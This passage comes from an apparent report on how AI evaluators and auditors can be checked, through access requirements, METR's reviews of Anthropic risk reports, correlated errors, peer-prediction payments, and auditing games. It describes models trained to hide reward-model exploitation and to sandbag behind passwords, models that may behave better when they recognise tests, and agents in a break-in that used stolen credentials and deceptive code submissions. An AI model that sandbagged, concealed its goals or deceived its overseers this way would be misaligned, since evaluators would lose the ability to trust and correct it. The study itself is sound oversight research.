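- **Detecting lies by language models.** Seeing one internal layer made most of the difference. When the network met kinds of lie it had not trained on, deeper access sometimes made it worse.

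A regulator could therefore base the access it requires on the verdict the evaluator has to reach. An evaluator that needs to rule out tampering by the developer has a strong claim to see a model's internal layers, while one that measures bias may do better with more queries. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models.

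Access also includes time, staff and the right to ask unwelcome questions. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. Knowing these details lets a reader judge the findings much better than knowing only that the investigation was independent.

The effort an evaluator must make is hard to specify. A rule requiring 200 hours of elicitation would be easy to check, but 200 hours of bad prompting would prove little. The evaluator would provide better evidence by recording every technique it tried, how many tokens it used and whether the model's score was still rising when it stopped. If the score was still rising, the evaluator should not claim to have found the limit of the model's ability.

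Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Social ties can also bias evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. METR's disclosure lets readers take its social ties into account, but does nothing to limit Anthropic's power to revoke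 its authority.

Evaluators should document their work so that an outsider can follow it. American auditing rules already require working papers that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could understand. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for AI. An audit card states who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also lists their assumptions, the limitations of the work, and their reasons for choosing the methods.

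Twenty evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside bodies, were given 0 on each point for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and on limitations (1.30), but badly on access (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only seven of the 20 gave any information on access, and only three gave any on selection or pay, none of them in full.

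Audit findings also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that audits of models go out of date fastest because new ways of attacking models keep appearing. Audits of the surrounding security systems last longer, and audits of committees and reporting lines last longest.

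Readers still need to know how much confidence an evaluation justifies. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for all frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Until they are, even an evaluator that follows the standard perfectly may be working from false information.

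### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic evaluates its own models and publishes risk reports. In 2026 METR reviewed several of these reports, acting as something like an inspector of Anthropic's evaluation work.

In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 acting against its developer's intentions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disputed whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model, so it did not depend entirely on Anthropic's evidence.

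The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research.

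The process review found that the report had reached the correct verdict without adequate support. That finding is a better guide to whether the next verdict will be right than an outcome measure, which would have recorded only that the report was correct.

Anthropic's next report, in August, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though a commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best tests of research tasks could no longer distinguish between strong models. This time the dispute was over an early-warning threshold, which Anthropic would cross when AI doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve.

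Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the confidential indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

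Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This only partly vindicates METR. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing its decision on the models it expects to build rather than those it has. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Both sides could therefore still be right about July.

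The public could not have found the gap between 1.97 and "not yet" without the confidential report, but it also has to trust METR's account of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review, says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing but cannot check the evidence itself.

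The terms had been worse a few weeks earlier, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Still, an evaluator that knows its review could be vetoed may soften the draft in advance.

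The November review came out 12 weeks after the report it examined, which is quick for financial auditing but slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a review may come out when its subject is nearly obsolete.

### The danger of ritual

People usually learn which methods work by seeing what happens when they use them. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, was found to have invented about $19m of stock and unpaid customer bills. Its auditors had followed the accepted procedures of the time, which did not require them to look inside the warehouses, so an inspector checking their work against those procedures would have found nothing wrong. After the fraud came to light, the profession made it standard to watch clients count their stock and to ask the clients' customers what they owed.

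AI evaluators may never have a scandal like McKesson & Robbins to expose what their procedures miss, or may have one only when it is too late to matter. Without known outcomes, the people who write the standard have to guess which steps are useful. Inspectors then check for those steps because the standard requires them, so evaluators perform them without anyone finding out whether they detect dangerous models.

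Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how this happens. Because it is hard to observe what an audit achieves, auditors check whether an organisation has systems of control instead of checking what those systems are supposed to control. Organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. When something goes wrong, people demand more audits, so failure reinforces auditing as a ritual. Ouchi had likewise matched ritual to work where nobody can measure the results or knows the right method, which is true of the hardest evaluations.

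In the audit example, the extra checking costs $12.5m for each miss it avoids. Suppose the steps in the standard also cost $1m but cut the chance of a miss only from 10% to 9%. Each avoided miss then costs $100m. The inspector sees full compliance in both cases, but fails an evaluator that spends its $1m on a better method outside the standard.

Existing proposals have some of these weaknesses. Staufer and colleagues scored how fully a report described its process, not how good the process was, so an evaluator could get a full score by explaining that nobody had reviewed its work. In the comparison by Gomez and colleagues, audits of committees and reporting lines are the cheapest and cause the least delay, while audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger. Companies under pressure will be tempted to buy the cheapest audits. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing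 could become a "checkbox exercise".

Even METR uses outcomes as evidence when they are available. In March it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. In May its evidence included the absence of public reports that the model had automated research. If experienced reviewers with confidential access still want to know what happened afterwards, a checklist is unlikely to be enough.

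Some rules in a standard can be justified without evidence about outcomes. For example, we already know that a missing survey answer should not be counted as a "no", and that a test is flawed if the evaluator accidentally cut off the model's instructions. The objection that standards are mere ritual has little force against rules that forbid such mistakes. It is strongest against rules about how much elicitation is enough and which tests predict harm.

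Re-tests and planted faults (hidden abilities or tendencies deliberately built into a model) can supply some of the missing answers for those rules. Goyal and colleagues could measure the value of access only because they knew the right answers. A standards body could likewise plant faults and compare evaluators who follow a proposed rule with those who don't. If the first group found 80% of the faults and the second found 50%, about 39 tests in each group would give the body an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could drop a rule that made no difference after several such trials.

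Trials with planted dangers answer the objection only for dangers like the planted ones and models like those in the trial. The judges who predicted ordinary models' mathematics scores well were badly wrong about reasoning models. Following a standard that passed its trials one year may therefore no longer help evaluators find dangers the next, so the body would have to keep repeating the trials.

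### Due care as a legal standard

Courts applying a negligence rule already judge professionals by how they worked. In principle, the court asks what a competent evaluator would have done with the knowledge available at the time, so later discoveries should not count against the evaluator being judged.

People find it difficult to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants about a city's precautions against a flood. Of those deciding beforehand, 24% thought the city should pay for an extra precaution. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not having paid for it. Warning participants about hindsight made little difference. Negligence suits also usually begin with harm, so they do not reach careless evaluators whose misses never come to light. A regulator that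 inspects randomly chosen files soon after the evaluators' verdict avoids both problems, because it does not wait for harm and neither side knows yet how the model will turn out.

A written standard would make it easier to decide what due care required, and would protect careful evaluators from requirements invented afterwards. But following common practice should not be a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats without working radios lost two barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI evaluator that skipped an easy and well-known elicitation method could be liable on the same reasoning, even if every competitor had skipped it too.

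## Agreement among independent evaluators

An inspector who reads an evaluator's files can find careless work but usually cannot tell whether the verdict was right. A regulator could also have a second evaluator examine the same model. If the second finds a danger that the first missed, the mistake may come to light within weeks. If both clear the model, people will trust the verdict more, but this is justified only if the two would not have made the same mistake.

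### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose each of two evaluators misses 20% of dangers. If their misses are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of dangers escape both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the formula used earlier for two bonds gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%.

In the earlier example, 10 of 100 models were dangerous, and the evaluator missed 2 of them and wrongly flagged 9 harmless models. A model it cleared had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If a second evaluator with the same error rates also clears the model, the chance falls to 0.5% if their errors are unrelated, but only to 1.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If they always make the same errors, the chance stays at 2.4%.

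Two evaluators are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth about a model, one evaluator's verdict tells you nothing more about the other's. With *A* and *B* for the verdicts and *T* for the truth, the condition is

P(*A*, *B* | *T*) = P(*A* | *T*) × P(*B* | *T*)

Evaluators' misses can be correlated even if the evaluators never communicate, because some dangers are harder to find than others. Suppose two evaluators always find the same two thirds of dangers, and each independently misses each of the others 60% of the time. Each evaluator then misses 20% of all dangers, and both miss 12% (a third of 36%), so their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

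The verdicts alone cannot show whether the condition holds. Suppose two evaluators check 1,000 combinations of a model and a danger, and neither ever raises a false alarm. Each finds 80 dangers, and 64 of these are the same. At least two explanations fit:

| | Misses independent | Misses correlated (0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers both found | 64 | 64 |
| Dangers only one found | 32 | 32 |
| Dangers both missed | 4 | 104 |
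| Share of dangers each evaluator found | 80% | 40% |

The evaluators' reports are identical in the two cases. Someone who assumes the evaluators are independent will conclude that they missed 4 dangers together, when they may have missed 104.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) gives a method for estimating raters' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Its example is anaesthetists judging patients' fitness for an operation. The method first treats the most common answer in each case as probably right. It then estimates how often each rater departs from those answers, gives more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and recalculates the probable answers. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

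Estimating the share of models that are dangerous and the evaluators' error rates from yes-or-no verdicts alone normally takes at least three evaluators. Three evaluators can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and because the shares of the patterns must add up to 100%, they supply seven independent figures. That matches the number of unknowns: the share of models that are dangerous, and each evaluator's rates of misses and false alarms. Two evaluators supply only three figures for five unknowns.

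In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), Hui and Walter showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests, and applied the method to skin tests for tuberculosis. They used two groups of people, one with much more of the disease than the other. Each group supplies three figures, which gives six figures to solve for six unknowns: the two error rates of each test and the share of sick people in each group.

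Both methods assume conditional independence. They also assume that raters do better than chance, since otherwise the figures would fit equally well with every answer reversed. Dawid and Skene assume that a rater's error rates are the same for all cases with the same true answer. Hui and Walter assume that each test is equally accurate in both groups. A regulator might use older and newer AI models as the two groups, but a test that works on older models can fail badly on newer ones.

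With three raters, or with two tests and two groups, estimating error rates from agreement uses every available figure and leaves none to check whether the errors are independent. More raters provide figures for that check, but Albert and Dodd (2004) showed that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data almost equally well and still give different error rates. If most evaluators miss the same danger, the method treats their answer as correct and counts the finding of the evaluator who caught it as an error.

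There are also too few frontier models for such estimates to be precise. The methods work better for smaller judgments, such as whether a model cheated in each of several thousand test runs.

### Paying for informative agreement

Economists have designed payments that reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the peer-prediction method, which treats each rater's report as a forecast of what another rater will report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

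In the 100-model example, an evaluator that finds a danger should expect an independent colleague to flag the same model 43% of the time. One that finds nothing should expect a flag 12% of the time. The scheme therefore treats "dangerous" as a 43% forecast and "safe" as a 12% forecast. If the fee falls by $1m times the Brier score, as in the earlier example, an evaluator that found a danger loses $245,000 on average by reporting it and $343,000 by reporting "safe". Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no evaluator can do better by lying if the others are honest.

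*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring scheme in which people give both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of evaluators say "dangerous" when the group predicted 15%, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/15, or 0.69. This removes the advantage of siding with the majority, because someone who has found a danger has reason to think that others underestimate how many will find it. But the scheme needs many respondents, and only a handful of evaluators test a given frontier model.

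Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in 2021, pays forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another group of skilled forecasters. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity used it for questions that nobody could settle in time. If both groups are trying to be accurate, forecasters may best predict the other group's answer by estimating the truth. This fails when a forecaster has private evidence. If only one evaluator knows how to bypass a model's safeguards, it might put the chance of serious misuse at 30% but earn more by reporting the 1% it expects everyone else to report.

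Evaluators can also agree by always saying "safe" without testing anything. If both evaluators in the peer-prediction example do this, each loses only $14,000, compared with an average of $127,000 when both are honest. Neither has a reason to change, because flagging a model while the other clears it would cost $184,000. A researcher commenting on the blog post *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) points out that this kind of coordination can be stable under any scheme that scores people only against each other's reports.

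Later schemes make empty agreement less profitable. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an AI model by how much its answer improves a third model's prediction of another model's answer:

ln P(other's answer | this answer) − ln P(other's answer)

If everyone always says "safe", the prediction is already certain, so the score is zero. Honest evaluators in the 100-model example would average 0.04. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty if all participants start with the same beliefs. If beliefs differ, their proof requires a large and varied pool of participants. Even for fairly modest differences, their formula could give a pool of more than a thousand. A pool of that size is sufficient to guarantee the result, but a smaller one might be enough.

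Evaluators can still earn more by relying on the same easily obtained evidence than by testing honestly. Suppose both skip their own tests and flag the 17% of models that score highest on a public benchmark. Their verdicts always match, and their average score rises to 0.46, more than ten times the average from honest testing. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that participants have only their own private answers to go on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) showed that the problem is unavoidable when people can coordinate on low-effort signals. They also found that paying people for matching the truth in occasional spot checks gives better incentives than many peer-prediction schemes do. A regulator that can re-test some models would therefore do better to pay evaluators for matching the re-test results than for agreeing with each other.

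### Programs and language models that fail alike

Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

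Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

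Knight and Leveson could count these shared failures only because they had the reference program. Two earlier experiments counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could not have detected a shared error.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the model, the agent software or the programming language did not remove the shared failures. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

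Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Most of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Similarly, extra evaluators may protect well against one incompetent colleague but much less against a mistake that most of them make.

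Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. With that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

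These similarities matter when one model grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on a version of the questions with known answers (51% against 41%). Some proposals overlook this problem, such as *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which treats AI judges as conditionally independent because they run separately. Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, but their programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

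Independence is hardest to establish when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two evaluators each missed one danger in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same danger about once in a million. Confirming that rate would take tests on about three million known dangers, with no danger missed by both evaluators.

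### What AI evaluators have in common

Evaluators from different organisations often use the same public benchmarks, so a flaw in one affects all their verdicts. They may also depend on the same information from the developer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the model's software, written for outside assessors in general. If such a guide left out a setting that greatly improves the model, every assessor who followed it would underestimate the model in the same way. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's report. If several evaluators accept such terms, their published reports may agree partly because the developer removed the same things from each.

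The field is small, and many evaluators know each other or have worked together. METR and Redwood Research both put their names to the same investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three people carried it out, one of them a Redwood employee under contract to METR, so the two organizations' agreement is not independent confirmation of the findings.

The investigators also shared an AI assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Many of the agents' transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to analyse them with it. Greenblatt reports that the assistant often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was malicious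 and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI assistant to review the case, it replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. They say they could not have examined so much material in the time available without AI. A model from another developer would have been less likely to favor the agents, though its errors might still have been similar. People could also have read a random sample of the transcripts before seeing any summary, to estimate roughly how biased the summaries were.

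### Tests across companies and governments

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. This was closer to independent evaluation than hiring two similar contractors, because the companies had separate staff and tests, and each had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse.

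OpenAI (2025) described its reasoning models' good results in Anthropic's tests as "external validation" of its own results. Anthropic's results add some evidence because it used different tests. But one company's tests may not suit the other's models. For one set of conversations, OpenAI's testers had looked for prompts that defeated particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those prompts to Claude. Claude did well, as OpenAI had expected, because the prompts targeted OpenAI models' weaknesses. An automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one test of attempts to bypass safeguards, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for them.

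The exchange was probably most useful where the two companies' tests differed. Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and various kinds of bizarre behaviour, which OpenAI called specialised domains. A second evaluator that runs different tests can find a danger the first never considered, though the results are then harder to compare.

Government institutes also have to choose between repeating each other's tests and running different ones. If several institutes run the same tasks on the same model and get the same score, they show that the test is repeatable, but they will all miss any danger the tasks do not cover. Not every institute in the international network's joint exercises ran the models, so a report that names ten institutes does not represent ten tests. When the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, each ran its own tests. This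 covered a wider range of tasks but gave less direct confirmation of any one result.

### Disagreement as the more useful signal

Two evaluators who agree may both be wrong. But if one says a model can do something dangerous and the other says it cannot, at least one is wrong, and the first can often settle the question by demonstrating the ability. A regulator can therefore use disagreements to decide where to look, even when nobody knows how accurate either evaluator is.

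Using a second evaluator can also raise *r* considerably. If two evaluators each miss 20% of dangers independently, the second will flag 80% of the dangers the first missed. With a correlation of 0.5, it will still flag 40%, which is more than the estimated one third of corporate frauds that come to light. If someone resolves every disagreement correctly, *r* is 0.4 and the break-even penalty in the audit example falls to about $31m, compared with $83m when a body re-tests 30% of verdicts. The drawbacks are the cost of a second full evaluation for every model and the many false alarms the regulator has to investigate. In the 100-model example with a correlation of 0.5, the evaluators would disagree about roughly ten models, of which fewer than two would be dangerous.

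A majority vote would discard much of this information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the majority answer was wrong even though some model had the right one. Without an answer key, nobody could have known which dissenter to believe, but a regulator can ask a dissenting evaluator to demonstrate its finding.

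Some disagreements come from the evaluators' methods rather than the model. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. Two evaluators that counted cheating differently would have published very different figures from the same runs, and readers would have asked why. Had they counted it the same way, they might have agreed closely and never mentioned the choice. Disagreement is least useful for verdicts about small risks, because neither evaluator can show that its figure is right. They can still identify the assumption on which they differ and test it.

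Evaluators that expect trouble when they disagree will try to avoid disagreeing, as rating agencies did when they matched more lenient rivals. A regulator could have each evaluator file its verdict before seeing the other's, and pay a bonus to either one if it demonstrates a danger the other missed. It should also choose evaluators that use different methods, even if this makes their results harder to compare.

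## Testing evaluators on models with planted faults

Two evaluators who clear the same model may have made the same mistake, and neither report would show it. To measure how much evaluators miss, a regulator can train a hidden capability or tendency into a model, give the model to evaluators who don't know what was planted, and count what they find. Because the regulator knows the planted faults, every miss comes to light, so *r* is 1 for these models.

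### Laboratories, fingerprint examiners and airport screeners

American medical laboratories regularly receive test samples whose contents the sender knows. For fungus tests, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets a pass mark of 80% and generally gives zero to a laboratory that skips a round. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful performance. In New York, a laboratory that fails two out of three rounds may have to stop testing, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Critique January 2011* (2011).

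In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, or 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of the same finger, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. One reason for the difference is that the profession considers a false match the worse mistake. A test of AI evaluators likewise has to include models without faults, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

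No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six.

Tests of firearms examiners show how such scores can mislead. Examiners compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them, and they usually get at most 1% of test items wrong. Laboratories need the tests for accreditation, and examiners cite the results in court. But *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that the tests are usually easy, and that the president of a major supplier acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. In a 2023 test, examiners wrongly matched bullets from a different gun in 19% of the comparisons that were not trivially easy. About half the answers were "inconclusive", which the supplier marked as correct, partly because it was the most common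 answer.

In covert tests of American airport screeners in 2015, undercover agents got weapons and fake explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts (Fortune, 2015). Even with only 70 attempts, the 95% interval for the screeners' detection rate is 1% to 12%. The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lost the job over the results (The Washington Times, 2015). In 2017 the failure rate was still about 80%, according to a source cited by Fortune (2017), and the inspectors made eight secret recommendations. Passengers never see the details, but the inspectors send their classified reports to the TSA and to committees of Congress (*Testimony of Deputy Assistant*, 2019).

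### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in an AI model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. The fault was a tendency to seek high scores from reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general tendency and not just 47 separate habits.

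Four teams investigated:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the tendency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but one type of tool forbidden | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Could only send the model messages | Over 70 | No |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in one set of training data. A tendency that arises by accident may have no documents describing it. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the related behaviours. Its failure suggests that access matters a great deal, though the teams also differed in size and experience.

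Other researchers have hidden capabilities by training models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to prove that the capability is there. Better prompts could bring out a hidden ability to answer multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Only further training brought out programming ability, which the researchers had hidden with a more robust method.

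The UK AI Security Institute used password-locked models to test whether evaluators can recognise sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the main game, in which a team of three or four people examined five models. Two were sandbagging, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, the team had identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

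The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, no better than if it had flagged all five. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. An evaluator can therefore measure what a model can do without being able to tell whether the model was holding back.

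In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 tendencies, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Another tool reduced its success rate to 22.3%, partly by making models report faults they did not have.

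These rates would have been lower if the investigator had been allowed only one guess. All 56 models had a planted tendency, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model.

### What 18 out of 20 proves

Suppose an evaluator finds 18 of 20 planted faults. The best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, but luck may have raised or lowered its score. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval of 68% to 99%. The lower end is the detection rate at which the evaluator would find 18 or more faults 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would find 18 or fewer 2.5% of the time. The evaluator may therefore miss anywhere from about 1% to almost a third of such faults.

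In the earlier example of 100 models, each cleared model would have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous if the detection rate were 90%. That chance would be 3.8% if the detection rate were at the low end of its interval, and 0.15% if it were at the high end.

More tests narrow the interval slowly. A score of 20 out of 20 still leaves a range from 83% to 100%, and 180 out of 200 gives 85% to 94%. At the pace of the British game's first phase, 32 person-hours per model, testing an evaluator on 200 models would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of one person's work.

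The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 20 models contained only four kinds of fault, planted five times each, an evaluator that recognised a kind once would probably recognise it every time, and the 20 tests would provide little more evidence than four. In AuditBench, the investigator with only chat access found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. The investigator's overall score therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. A regulator should publish detection rates for each kind of fault as well as the total.

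### Are planted faults like natural ones?

If planted faults are easier to find than real dangers, a high score on them is weak evidence that an evaluator would find the real ones. Evidence suggests that some planted faults are easier to find. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a model on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models made this way and found that the training leaves traces in a model's internal activity that can reveal the subject. A fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave no such trace.

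Planting a fault can also make it harder to find, because the planting can damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a model with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Training had taught it to answer only "yes" or "no", so it gave no explanation when an investigator asked for one. They also re-examined 19 models with harmless quirks, planted by several training methods, from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). One tool for reading a model's internal activity revealed the quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

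Sometimes a planted fault barely shows in the model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted tendency in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an evaluator that found no such tendency in one of the other six might have been right. Test designers should therefore confirm that each fault is present before testing evaluators on it, as they can for a hidden capability by entering the password that unlocks it.

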